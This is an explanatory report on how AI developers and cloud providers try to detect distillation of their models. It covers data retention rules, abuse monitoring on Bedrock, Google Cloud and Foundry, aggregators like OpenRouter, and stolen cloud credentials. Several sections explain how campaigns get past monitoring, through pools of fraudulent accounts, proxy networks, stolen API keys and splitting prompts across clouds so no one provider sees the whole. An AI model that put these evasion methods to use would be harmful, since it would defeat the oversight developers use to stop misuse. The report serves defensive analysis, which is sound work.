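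Anthropic has restricted ZDR for its strongest models. Since 9 June 2026, it has required customers to accept 30 days of data retention for what it calls Covered Models, which now include all its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic says the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors don't do the same.

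The rule doesn't apply to Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Anthropic says Alibaba copied. Anthropic has also made an exception for Fable. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable under ZDR for their internal applications until a new system is ready.

That system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software searches it for patterns. Anthropic sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works well for a bank whose key has leaked, but a customer that is distilling Claude would receive the warning itself. Anthropic lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials among the things the system looks for, but doesn't mention distillation.

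OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, is better in this respect. The customer still controls access to the text, but OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. Neither company has said publicly whether its system can compare the stored traffic of two customers who appear unrelated. Without such a comparison, the system could miss a campaign split among several organisations.

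A newly created fraudulent account probably wouldn't be approved for zero data retention (ZDR). The greater danger is that an approved customer lets outsiders use its access or has its API key stolen. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, but that doesn't help OpenAI find out what happened when access is misused.

### How much the developer can see

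A developer gets its fullest view of the five kinds of information described earlier through its own API, because it holds the customer's account, takes the payment and receives the requests directly.

| Information | Developer's view | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Moderate | The customer supplies the name and any documents |
| Payment | Good | The person paying may be buying for somebody else |
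| Network origin | Moderate | The address may belong to a proxy |
| Content | Full at the time of the request | The text is usually gone within two months, or at once under ZDR |
| Pattern over time | Good for one account | The developer has to discover which accounts belong together |

A false identity makes much of the developer's other information about an account less useful. The developer may have weeks of accurate logs, a working card and an address in a permitted country. It can close the account, but it won't know who opened it or which other accounts the same person controls.

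### How fraudulent accounts get in

The simplest way to get access is to register an account falsely. The company named on the account may not exist, or may exist only to hide the real user, like the shell company that Anthropic says MiniMax used. Thieves can also steal a genuine customer's API key, in which case the account's registration details are accurate.

Developers offer free credits to attract customers, and these make a large pool of accounts cheaper because each new account may come with its own allowance. A Console organisation linked to one of Anthropic's Team subscriptions can receive $500 of API credit a month, and Anthropic moves the organisation to at least the Build tier so that it can spend the full amount. Team subscribers pay for their plan, so this credit isn't free, but an account's spending limit can rise this way without a long record of API use.

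The third way to gain access is through special programmes. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called "the pathways most commonly exploited for setting up fraudulent accounts". It didn't say how many accounts came through each programme or what the applicants had falsified.

These programmes are probably vulnerable because they serve people who often lack the records that a developer would normally check. A student has no company, a new start-up has no trading history, and an independent security researcher may have neither. Security researchers also have good reasons to send prompts that would look alarming from anyone else. If Anthropic demanded enough documents to exclude every impostor, it would probably also exclude some of the people the programmes are meant to help.

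Group access can also leave some users unverified. Under a scheme that Anthropic describes as support for 10,000 scientists, a verified principal investigator (the head of a research group) can get a Team subscription and add the rest of the group to free seats. If Anthropic verifies only the investigator, it relies on that person to decide who else belongs to the group. Nothing suggests that anyone has abused this scheme.

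### Sixteen million exchanges, 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's February figures show that a single fraudulent account needs to make few exchanges. The 24,000 accounts made 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each. A help desk that uses Claude to answer one question a minute makes 480 exchanges in an eight-hour day, so it would pass 670 during the second morning.

The rate limits of the time would hardly have slowed such an account. In October 2025, Anthropic allowed customers on its lowest tier 50 requests and 8,000 output tokens a minute for most models. At that output limit, 670 exchanges would have taken about 84 minutes if each reply was 1,000 tokens long. With replies of 10,000 tokens, enough for a great deal of reasoning, they would have taken 14 hours. The monthly spending cap of $100 would also have covered them if each exchange cost less than 15 cents.

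The number of exchanges varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. Even if it used 999, that is about 3,400 exchanges per account, five times the overall average. That leaves at least 23,000 accounts for the other two campaigns, with a combined average of at most about 570 exchanges per account.

Differences within a campaign may be just as large. If Anthropic had banned half of the 24,000 accounts after ten exchanges each, the other half would have sent about 1,320 each on average, and some would probably have sent far more.

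Anthropic also didn't say how long the February campaigns lasted. An account that sends 670 requests in an afternoon looks quite different from one that sends them over six months. Accounts in Anthropic's later Alibaba case averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day at the peak, so a typical account could have passed the February average of 670 in less than a day.

Some of the accounts were probably busier than the average suggests. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic excluded the unrelated requests from its count of 16 million exchanges, as it should have, the accounts that carried them sent more than 670 exchanges each.

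A per-account limit can't stop a pool of this size. If Anthropic had allowed only 100 exchanges per account per day, 24,000 accounts could still have sent 2.4 million a day and reached 16 million within a week. The help desk would have hit the same limit in under two hours. Lowering the limit would hurt more genuine customers, while the operator could make up the difference by adding accounts.

Spending caps have the same problem. On the Start tier, where the cap is $500 a month, 24,000 accounts could together spend $12 million a month.

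Using a pool of accounts gets around the spending cap on a single account, makes each account less conspicuous, and means the operator loses little when Anthropic bans one. These advantages probably matter more than speed. The lowest standard limits that Anthropic now publishes for its Opus 4 models are 1,000 requests and 400,000 output tokens a minute, so a single account running day and night could produce 16 million replies of 1,000 tokens each in about four weeks if nobody stopped it. The Start tier's spending cap would stop it long before then, and so would anyone at Anthropic who looked at the account.

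Limits per account still have some value because they force the operator to open more accounts. Each account needs a registration and a payment method, and any detail that two accounts share can help the developer link them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic in identical patterns. Anthropic took the traffic patterns as a sign of load balancing, which means spreading work over several accounts or machines so that none is overloaded.

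### From an account to a researcher

Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the February accounts to individuals at DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though the accounts were falsely registered.

It isn't clear how this information reached Anthropic. The laboratories used commercial proxy services, which should make the original user harder to identify. Either the proxies passed on details they could have removed, or some employees connected to Claude more directly. Anthropic hasn't said which, so the case doesn't prove that a developer can identify a customer through a well-run proxy.

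These are also the cases Anthropic could attribute, because somebody at each laboratory left identifying details in the requests and Anthropic still had the records when it looked. A more careful laboratory might leave only a group of suspicious accounts that Anthropic could ban but not link to a company. Those accounts wouldn't appear in a table of campaigns by company.

Even a correct match shows only who sent a request. An engineer at DeepSeek might use Claude for a personal project, against Anthropic's rules but without any plan to train a model on the replies. Anthropic needed the metadata to identify the laboratory, and it needed the content and frequency of the prompts to show distillation. It could get both from its own API if it examined the prompts before they were deleted.

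## Cloud providers and hijacked accounts

A bank that already runs its systems on Amazon's cloud may prefer to buy Claude there too. The charges go on its existing bill, its staff use their existing logins, and its lawyers have already approved the supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude this way. How much Anthropic sees of such a customer depends mainly on which company runs the model, which varies among the three clouds.

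### Who runs Claude on each cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Claude on its own machines for Amazon Bedrock customers. It keeps a separate "model deployment account" for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates. AWS says the Bedrock team owns these accounts and the developers can't access them. When a customer sends a request, AWS checks the credentials and quota, returns Claude's answer, and charges the customer. The request never passes through Anthropic.

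AWS customers can also buy Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* explains that AWS handles only login and billing. A new customer gives Anthropic an owner's email address and the organisation's name, type, country and intended use. Signing up always creates a new Anthropic organisation, even if the company already has one. A company that also buys Claude directly from Anthropic therefore appears in Anthropic's records as two organisations, and Anthropic has to work out that they are the same company.

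Google Cloud also offers two versions, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* describes the first, in which Google runs the model, sends the invoice, sets the quotas and governs how the data is handled. Customers of this version must still follow Anthropic's commercial terms, according to Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

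Microsoft offers Claude through Foundry, its service for AI models, but Anthropic runs the model. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Microsoft's documentation names Anthropic as the seller and operator, although the charges appear on the customer's Azure bill. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Microsoft's machines and one on Anthropic's. With the first option, any prompts and replies that Anthropic keeps stay on Microsoft's machines, while Anthropic's systems receive scores from the safety classifiers, identifiers, and usage and billing data.

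| Product | Who runs Claude | Who sells and bills | Who stores prompts | Who reviews abuse | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, for Fable 5 and 5.1 only | AWS | No prompts or replies |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic sells, AWS bills | Anthropic, as on its own API | Anthropic | Prompts, replies and organisation details |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google bills, under Anthropic's terms | Google, with all Fable and Mythos traffic logged | Google, with automated tools from Anthropic for some models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic, according to Google |
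| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic sells, Microsoft bills | Anthropic, on Microsoft's machines or its own | Anthropic | Prompts, replies, identifiers and usage |

Microsoft's arrangement for Claude is unusual, because Microsoft hosts many other developers' models itself. For models offered through what it calls serverless deployment, Microsoft is the data processor, meaning it handles the data on the customer's behalf. A developer can therefore see much of its traffic on one cloud and almost none on another, and how much developers can see may also differ considerably within the same cloud.

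### Amazon's change of course over Fable

Until June 2026, AWS told Bedrock customers that it did not store their prompts or the models' replies, and that no person reviewed them. An early June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* included both statements and said that the abuse checks were fully automated. AWS could share the classifiers' metrics with a model's developer, but not the text.

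This changed with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that, to use it, customers had to turn on a setting that sent their prompts and the model's replies to Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days, and its staff could review some of it. AWS stated the condition in its launch announcement.

Some customers objected strongly. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that Bedrock's whole value had been its neutral position between companies and model developers. A healthcare customer whose patient data agreement was with AWS asked whether it would now need a separate one with Anthropic. Customers had chosen Bedrock partly because Anthropic couldn't see their prompts, which is why it's hard for a developer to demand full logs from a cloud company.

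The arrangement lasted three days, until AWS announced on 12 June that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users, citing a US export control directive. Fable 5 later returned to general sale, and AWS has since changed the condition. AWS's *Data retention* now calls the sharing setting "legacy" and says Bedrock doesn't share customers' content with developers. Instead, AWS stores Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and does any human review itself.

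Anthropic thus got the review it wanted, but AWS conducts it. The current version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes an exception for customers who qualify for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until the end of 2026, they can use both Fable models without any text being stored.

Bedrock still doesn't store prompts or replies for Claude models released before Fable 5, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7. If a laboratory collected answers from these Opus models through Bedrock today, AWS would have billing and usage records, but neither AWS nor Anthropic would have the text to examine afterwards.

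Google's position is less clear. Its documentation says that customers must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic with Anthropic, and Google Cloud describes a "tamper-proof" log that reaches the developer's safety team in real time. But in July Anthropic told customers that the data retained for these models stays in Google's cloud. The sharing requirement doesn't mention the later 5.1 models, so it may be left over from June, when AWS had the same one. If Google still enforces it, Anthropic can see much more of Fable's traffic on Google Cloud than on Bedrock.

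### What the cloud companies look for

Cloud companies designed most of their monitoring to catch harmful content. The June version of AWS's documentation describes classifiers that label a prompt or reply with a type of harm, such as incitement to violence, and a level of confidence. AWS then checks the results for repeated violations. These classifiers, like Google's scans of its own API, would rarely flag a distiller's prompts.

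AWS now says its checks may look for breaches of a model developer's terms as well as its own. That could include distillation, though AWS doesn't mention it. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. This sensibly protects customers' privacy, but it also means AWS discards prompts that look harmless individually.

Google has stricter rules for stronger models:

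- For its ordinary models, Google may log prompts after a classifier detects something suspicious, and keep them for up to 90 days. Customers who have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.
- For outside models that it designates "Advanced AI", Google logs every prompt and reply for up to 30 days. Both Google and the developer use automated tools to search them. The category covers all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna.
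- For a cybersecurity version of Gemini 4 Argon, Google may keep logs for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment and turn them into "anonymized shingles".

Shingles are short, overlapping pieces of a text. Two prompts written from the same template share many shingles, so software can find near-copies without anybody reading them. Google doesn't say it uses shingles to detect distillation, but they would suit the purpose well, since Anthropic identified campaigns partly by their highly repetitive prompts.

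By default, Google doesn't log prompts for abuse monitoring on its ordinary models when the customer has negotiated a master agreement. Google presumably knows these companies better than it knows someone who signs up with a credit card, and the exemption is reasonable if the company is what it claims to be and keeps control of its account. But anyone else who gets into the account also gets the exemption.

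Microsoft says that its systems and staff analyse prompts and replies for the models it sells directly, looking for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its rules. It similarly allows customers it calls "managed" to apply to have this monitoring modified.

When AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the address on the account to ask for an explanation. It can suspend a customer who doesn't answer or doesn't comply.

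### Who holds which piece

Bedrock and Foundry split the five kinds of information in different ways.

| Information | AWS, on Bedrock | Anthropic, on Bedrock | Microsoft, on Foundry | Anthropic, on Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The AWS account holder | None documented | The Azure subscriber | Identifiers, which may not name the company |
| Payment | Full | None documented | Full | Usage and billing data |
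| Network origin | The address that sent the request | None documented | The address that sent the request | Whatever Microsoft passes on |
| Content | Full at the time, stored only for some models | None | Anthropic handles it | Full at the time, then subject to its retention rules |
| Pattern over time | Traffic on AWS | None, unless AWS shares it | Usage on Azure | Claude traffic on Foundry and on Anthropic's own API |

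On Foundry, Microsoft knows who the customer is, while Anthropic handles the prompts. Each reply carries two reference numbers, one for each company's systems, and Anthropic asks customers to quote both when they report a problem. An investigator tracing suspicious prompts to the company that sent them would also have to match Microsoft's records with Anthropic's.

Bedrock is different because AWS has both the customer's identity and the content of each request, at least while Claude is answering. But AWS can't compare those requests with the rest of Claude's traffic. Suppose a distiller sends 40,000 versions of one prompt, 10,000 each through Anthropic's API, Foundry, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Anthropic could find the 20,000 sent through its API and Foundry, because it handles that traffic itself. AWS and Google would each have 10,000, mixed in with other customers' requests, and might not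 know that anyone else had received the same prompt.

This has happened in some form. Anthropic said in February that proxy services spread fraudulent accounts across its API and third-party clouds. It also said that Moonshot's accounts covered several access pathways, which made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with cloud providers. AWS could use these to search its account records for a known network address or name, but it couldn't search for a known prompt in text it never stored.

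If the three laboratories used Bedrock, Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges probably leaves out most of what they obtained through it, unless AWS helped with the count. At the time, Bedrock stored no prompts and shared at most some metrics. Anthropic hasn't said how many of the exchanges came through cloud providers.

### Where the developer's regional rules apply

In September 2025 Anthropic spelled out that its regional restrictions also cover any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places it doesn't serve. On its own API, Anthropic collects the customer's details and decides whether to accept the customer.

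When a model is sold through a cloud provider, the provider may be the one enforcing the same rule. Customers of Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's commercial terms and tell Anthropic their country and type of organisation, so Anthropic can check them much as it would check a direct customer. Google's customers are also bound by Anthropic's terms, but Google has the account records. New Foundry customers accept marketplace terms and select an industry, while Microsoft holds the Azure subscription. On Bedrock, AWS is in the best position to notice that a customer's address or owner is in the wrong country.

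Ownership is harder to check than location. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary can have a real office, bank account and network address in Singapore, and only company records would reveal its parent. A cloud provider may check those records for a large customer with a negotiated contract, but is less likely to do so for a small account paid by card.

Cloud companies have also applied different rules from the developer's, so a model that a developer blocks on its own API in one country may still be available there through a cloud provider. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China, but Microsoft said that eligible customers there could still use OpenAI's models through Azure, on servers outside the country.

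Cloud companies let customers choose the region where a model runs, usually to satisfy data protection rules. Google lets customers send Claude requests to the United States, the European Union or any region with free capacity, and Microsoft offers a US data zone. These settings don't restrict where the customer is, so a request that Google processes in Iowa may have come from anywhere Google accepts customers.

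The export control directive of June 2026 had a much broader effect than any of these rules. Anthropic had AWS block all users worldwide from Fable and Mythos, while Opus 4.8 and the other models stayed available.

### Stolen cloud accounts and API keys

Anyone who obtains a real customer's credentials can skip these checks, because the customer has already passed them. In May 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described such an attack and named it LLMjacking, after the large language models (LLMs) the attackers wanted to use. They broke into a system running an outdated version of Laravel, a common framework for building websites, and found cloud credentials there. They then tried the credentials on ten hosted model services. Sysdig concluded that the attackers meant to sell the access to other criminals.

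In the first cases, the attackers used models that the victim had already enabled. By September 2024, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024), they were trying to enable models with the stolen credentials, so a company that had never used Claude could receive a bill for it. Some thieves wanted free access for themselves, while others sold it to people whom a provider had banned or to buyers in sanctioned countries.

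A cloud credential is often worth more to a thief than an API key from a model developer, because a credential with broad permissions may open models from several developers, as well as the victim's databases and servers. An Anthropic key, by contrast, gives access to Anthropic's models, up to the account's limits. Both kinds of credential may also be stored together, for example in the settings file of a program that uses both.

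Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) shows how attackers get into cloud systems in general. Google's incident responders found that attackers had exploited identity weaknesses in 83 percent of the cases they handled in the second half of 2025. These cases covered several companies' clouds and online services, not just Google's:

- In 21 percent of cases, attackers used stolen credentials, belonging either to people or to software.
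- In another 21 percent, they came in through a third party that the victim trusted.
- In 17 percent they telephoned somebody, often an IT help desk, and talked their way in. In 12 percent they used email phishing.
- In 7 percent they took advantage of a mistake in configuration, such as credentials left in a poorly protected code repository.

The same report also says that in a sample of break-ins on Google Cloud itself, attackers exploited flaws in customers' software 44.5 percent of the time and weak or missing credentials 27.2 percent of the time. This seems to contradict the earlier figures, but the same theft can involve both causes. In Sysdig's first case, the attackers got in through a software flaw and then stole the credentials they found.

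None of Google's percentages measure LLMjacking. Most attackers were after data, and only 5 percent of cases involved taking over cloud infrastructure to support other attacks. The report is better evidence of how long a stolen credential can stay useful. In one case, attackers broke in during late 2025 with AWS keys that probably leaked in a 2022 security incident.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce this danger. Claude Platform on AWS offers keys that last no more than 12 hours. On Foundry, login tokens typically expire after about an hour, and Anthropic tells customers to use them instead of API keys for its Mythos models. A thief who copies one of these short-lived credentials from a log file has little time to use it, but someone who steals the longer-lived credentials used to create them can keep making new ones until the owner notices.

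### Why the victim pays, and how much

The provider has no immediate way to tell that somebody other than the owner is using a key or credential, so it charges the owner's account. The owner may learn of the theft from the bill.

In September 2024, Sysdig estimated that an attack could cost a victim over $100,000 a day, almost three times its estimate from earlier that year. This is what an attacker could run up, not the average loss, and Sysdig sells products that protect against such attacks. But the figure can be used to estimate roughly how much model use one stolen account could supply. If an exchange cost 15 cents, $100,000 would buy about 670,000 of them, and a thief would need less than six hours to pass the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February.

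The size of the loss depends heavily on how the customer pays. At $100,000 a day, a thief would reach the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier in about seven minutes and the $200,000 cap on its Scale tier in two days. Anthropic's direct customers also buy credits in advance, so the stolen use can stop when the balance runs out. Claude on Foundry has no prepaid balance. Anthropic meters use hourly, and the charges arrive on a monthly Azure invoice. Cloud quotas still limit how fast a thief can spend, but a large company may have requested high quotas for its own needs.

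### A real customer's identity

The name, payment record and years of history on a hijacked account are genuine, but they describe the customer rather than the person sending the requests. A fraudulent account differs in that its name is false but all of its activity belongs to the operator. Stricter checks at sign-up would keep out more fraudulent accounts, but they would still approve a customer whose account is later hijacked.

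The network address and the pattern of use are more informative in these cases. If a hospital in Ohio normally asks Claude to summarise notes during office hours, and its account starts sending coding problems all night from a data centre in another country, either company could notice if it keeps the right records. Anthropic says some recent misuse has involved credentials stolen from business customers, and that such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic can't do that monitoring itself on Bedrock. AWS can see the change in volume and address, but for most Claude models it has no stored prompts to compare with the new ones.

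The account's real owner can often best settle the question, since the hospital knows whether it has started a coding project. Anthropic recommends that customers on Google Cloud and Foundry keep at least 30 days of their own logs. InfoQ notes that AWS records activity on Bedrock's newer interface under a separate source in the customer's logs. A security team that watched only the older source would have missed a change to the data-sharing setting.

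Owning the account also helps a distiller when AWS emails the customer about a suspected violation, because the distiller can invent an explanation or move to another account. If the account was hijacked, the email goes to the victim, who can cancel the stolen credentials after reading it. However, a small firm that opened its cloud account years ago under a former employee's address may never see the message.

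In its December 2024 lawsuit over the deepfake service, Microsoft said the operators had stolen API keys from several Azure OpenAI customers, though it didn't know exactly how they had obtained all the keys. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft amended the complaint to name four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, some members built the tools, others adapted and supplied them, and users generated the images.

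That case concerned abusive images. The public evidence that AI laboratories have distilled models through hijacked accounts is weaker. PromptRiskDB's *AI Service Proxies*, which reproduces an entry from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says that thieves resell hijacked accounts through proxy services and that distillers use such services. It takes the first claim from Sysdig's 2024 research and the second from Anthropic's February post, but neither source traces a stolen key to a training set. Anthropic calls the 24,000 accounts in its February cases fraudulent but hasn't said whether any belonged to real customers.

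## Aggregators and products built on other companies' models

A programmer who wants to compare Claude, GPT and Gemini could open an account with each model's developer, but many programmers instead use an aggregator, which offers all the models through a single account, bill and programming interface. The programmer is then a customer of the aggregator, which is itself a customer of the developers. Coding assistants built on another company's model involve a similar arrangement.

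### How a request passes through an aggregator

OpenRouter, founded in early 2023, calls itself the first and largest service of this kind. In August 2026, when announcing its sale to the payments company Stripe, OpenRouter (2026) claimed to process more than 10 trillion tokens a day from over 400 models, for more than 10 million developers and companies. These figures are a poor measure of how much Claude or GPT it sells. The Indian Express' *Stripe to buy OpenRouter* notes that programmers first adopted OpenRouter mainly to use open-weight models, many of them from Chinese laboratories.

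Ten trillion tokens a day is about 7 billion a minute, so the billions of tokens that the US agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling could be as little as a minute of OpenRouter's total traffic. An aggregator of this size would have to look at individual accounts to notice such a campaign, because it wouldn't show up in overall volume.

Suppose the firm in Lyon now sends its question through OpenRouter. The firm's program attaches an OpenRouter key and names a model. OpenRouter finds the firm's account, checks that it has credit, and chooses a supplier, since several companies may run the same model. It then sends a new request to that supplier from its own servers, using a key the supplier accepts, and returns the reply to the firm.

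The software that makes this choice is called a router. It may choose based on price, speed and reliability, and if one supplier fails it can try another. AI Gateway, a comparable service from the web-hosting company Vercel, can get Claude from Google's cloud or either of Amazon's two products, and can switch to another model if the first fails. One customer's requests for Claude might reach Anthropic in the morning and Amazon in the afternoon without the customer doing anything. The US agencies list automated switching between pathways as a distillation tactic, but aggregators offer it to everyone as protection against outages.

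### Shared keys and the customer's own

OpenRouter's customers normally buy credits in advance, and their requests are sent with OpenRouter's own API keys. If OpenRouter passed on no other information, the model's developer would see a single very large customer making a wide range of requests. The developer could limit or block that customer, but some users would then lose access because of other users' requests.

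Pooling also weakens the spending tiers that developers use to limit new accounts. A direct customer on Anthropic's Start tier can spend up to $500 a month. Under OpenRouter's *Terms of Service*, a customer can buy up to $25,000 of credits in one transaction. OpenRouter may set lower limits for customers it doesn't yet trust, but Anthropic's tiers apply to OpenRouter as a whole.

Customers can also bring their own key (BYOK). The firm in Lyon would open an account with OpenAI, give OpenRouter the key, and pay OpenAI for the tokens. OpenAI would then have a named account for the firm, much as if it had bought directly, although the requests would still arrive from OpenRouter's servers. On its pay-as-you-go plan, OpenRouter doesn't charge for the first $25,000 of such use each month.

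This separation isn't complete. If a customer's key fails or hits a rate limit, OpenRouter by default sends the request through its own shared access, though customers can turn this off. Ramp, a financial software company, describes the same default for its router in *Bring your own key*. This keeps the customer's application running, but the model developer may see part of the customer's traffic under the customer's name and the rest under the aggregator's.

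| Information | The aggregator | The developer, with a shared key | The developer, with the customer's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account holder's contact details | The aggregator, perhaps with a coded user identifier | The customer's own account |
| Payment | The customer's card or crypto wallet | The aggregator's payments | The customer's payments |
| Network origin | The address that sent the request | The aggregator's servers, perhaps with a country attached | The aggregator's servers, perhaps with a country attached |
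| Content | Full at the time, stored only in some cases | Full at the time | Full at the time |
| Pattern over time | The customer's traffic through that aggregator | Many customers mixed together, unless identifiers separate them | The customer's traffic, apart from any that moved to a shared key |

The last two columns apply only when the developer runs the model. If the router sends a Claude request to Bedrock, an investigator would have to ask the aggregator who the customer was. Bedrock stores no text for most Claude models, so the investigator might find that nobody still had the prompts.

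### What OpenRouter asks of its customers

OpenRouter can require an email address or other contact details when someone registers. It takes cards through Stripe and cryptocurrency through Coinbase. A crypto wallet is much weaker evidence of identity than a company card, since a wallet doesn't need a name attached. OpenRouter forbids false identities, multiple accounts for one user, and reselling access to models. These rules give it grounds to close an account but don't help it detect violations.

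Developers' regional restrictions still apply. Under OpenRouter's terms, a customer may not use a model if its developer excludes the customer's country or the organisation the customer acts for, and may not use a VPN or proxy to get around these restrictions. OpenRouter also tries to tell the model's supplier which country each API request came from, but warns that the information isn't always accurate.

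A country label would help Anthropic refuse an ordinary user in Beijing, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer in Singapore has a Chinese owner. OpenRouter can demand information from customers to confirm they comply with a developer's terms, and suspend those who don't answer. The developer would presumably have to alert OpenRouter to a suspicious customer first, because OpenRouter had only 90 employees in August and checking the ownership of its 10 million customers would be a large undertaking.

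OpenRouter doesn't store prompts and replies by default. It uses a model to sort prompts into categories for its public usage rankings, but says it discards the text afterwards and doesn't link the categories to accounts. Some features, such as batch processing, need temporary storage. The default protects customers' privacy, but it also means that OpenRouter, like a developer under zero data retention, usually can't compare an account's old prompts.

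Customers who opt into logging give OpenRouter a permanent licence to use their prompts and replies for its own business, including selling them in anonymised form. Such data has buyers, and Anthropic says SenseTime is one of them, but the licence isn't evidence that OpenRouter has sold anything to an AI laboratory.

OpenRouter can suspend a customer's access to a model if the model's developer asks, and the customer must then settle the matter with the developer. This is the most useful control a developer has here, because it removes one customer without affecting the others. But the developer must first tell OpenRouter which customer to suspend.

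### Identifiers for users the developer can't see

Developers ask intermediaries to attach a code for each user. OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. Its *Safety best practices* recommends the identifier, but doesn't require it, for products where individuals interact with a model. OpenAI suggests hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, but nobody can directly reverse the string.

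If an app with 40 users sends OpenAI 1,000 requests and 900 of them carry the same identifier, OpenAI can see that one user sent most of them. It can then read those prompts together, ask the app's owner about that user, and act against the user without cutting off the other 39. OpenAI can't learn the user's name, employer or country from the identifier.

The identifier also doesn't reliably connect one person's use of two services. If each app hashes its own internal user number, OpenAI receives two unrelated strings. If both apps hash the same email address in the same way, the strings match, and OpenAI could also hash an address it already suspected and look for a match. The app's owner chooses the identifiers and may have no reason to help OpenAI find a profitable customer.

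Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a code of up to 64 characters that the app's owner supplies. Vercel forwards the code with requests for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta models, even when a cloud company runs the model. When an Anthropic model runs on Amazon's Bedrock, the code goes to Amazon, not Anthropic.

OpenRouter combines the code with other information into a hashed identity, which it sends instead of the original code when a supplier requires one, according to its *User Tracking* page. If the app's owner supplies no code, all the app's users share one identity, and a block on one user can affect everyone on the account. A developer that receives these identities can tell one OpenRouter account from another, so pooled customers don't always look like a single customer. OpenRouter doesn't specify which suppliers require an identity. A June version of the page presented the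 code only as a way for customers to organise their own reports.

Anthropic has long had an optional field for a user code and is now testing a more detailed system. With Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a platform registers each customer and attaches the profile's number to that customer's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* distinguishes individual users of a product from companies to which the platform resells Claude. A profile can include a name, a country, a hashed email address, and the date the customer joined the platform.

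With those details, Anthropic could notice, for example, that 200 companies joined a reseller in the same week and all began asking for worked solutions to coding problems. But every field is optional, and Anthropic doesn't verify what the platform enters. The system also lets a platform send its customer a link to a verification portal. The portal could matter more than the profile, because Anthropic would no longer have to rely only on the platform's description.

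### Privacy feature or cover

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI describe aggregators as services that "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection". The agencies are broadly right about the obfuscation, since a request sent through an aggregator reaches the developer from a different network address, often under a different key, and with the user's identity removed or hashed.

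The phrase "to avoid detection" is harder to defend as a description of aggregators in general. OpenAI asks intermediaries to hash usernames so that they don't send it identifying information. Anthropic tells them to leave names, email addresses and phone numbers out of its older user field, according to RubyDoc.info's *Anthropic::Models::Beta::BetaMetadata*. An aggregator that follows these instructions obscures user metadata for ordinary privacy reasons. The network address also changes simply because one server is making a request on behalf of another.

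The agencies also advise American AI companies to compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which suggests that the agencies don't think aggregators are generally complicit. Whatever the aggregator intended, a distiller still benefits from the privacy feature, and the developer has less information.

OpenAI made a narrower accusation in its February letter to the House committee. It said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees were developing ways to reach its models through "obfuscated third-party routers" and other means of masking their source, according to a Reuters report in The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI based this on an internal review.

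The quoted passage names no service, so "routers" may not refer to OpenRouter and its competitors. The word could mean an open aggregator, a private relay that DeepSeek's employees ran through somebody else's server, or a grey-market proxy. "Obfuscated" fits the last two better than it fits a company that publishes its terms and accepts credit cards. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a separate complaint by OpenAI about unauthorised resellers, so OpenAI may have meant something else by "routers".

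The passage also gives no number of requests, and it concerns accounts associated with employees. OpenAI evidently connected those accounts to DeepSeek despite the masking, though the passage includes no explanation of how. Just Security treats the letter as corroboration of Anthropic's February account. The letter supports the claim that DeepSeek's staff disguised their access, but it can't confirm Anthropic's figures.

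### Products with a model inside

A coding assistant hides its users from the model's developer in much the same way. The company behind the assistant buys access to a model through an API and sells programmers an editor that can write and correct code. The model's developer sees the company's API key and servers, while the company knows who subscribed and how they paid.

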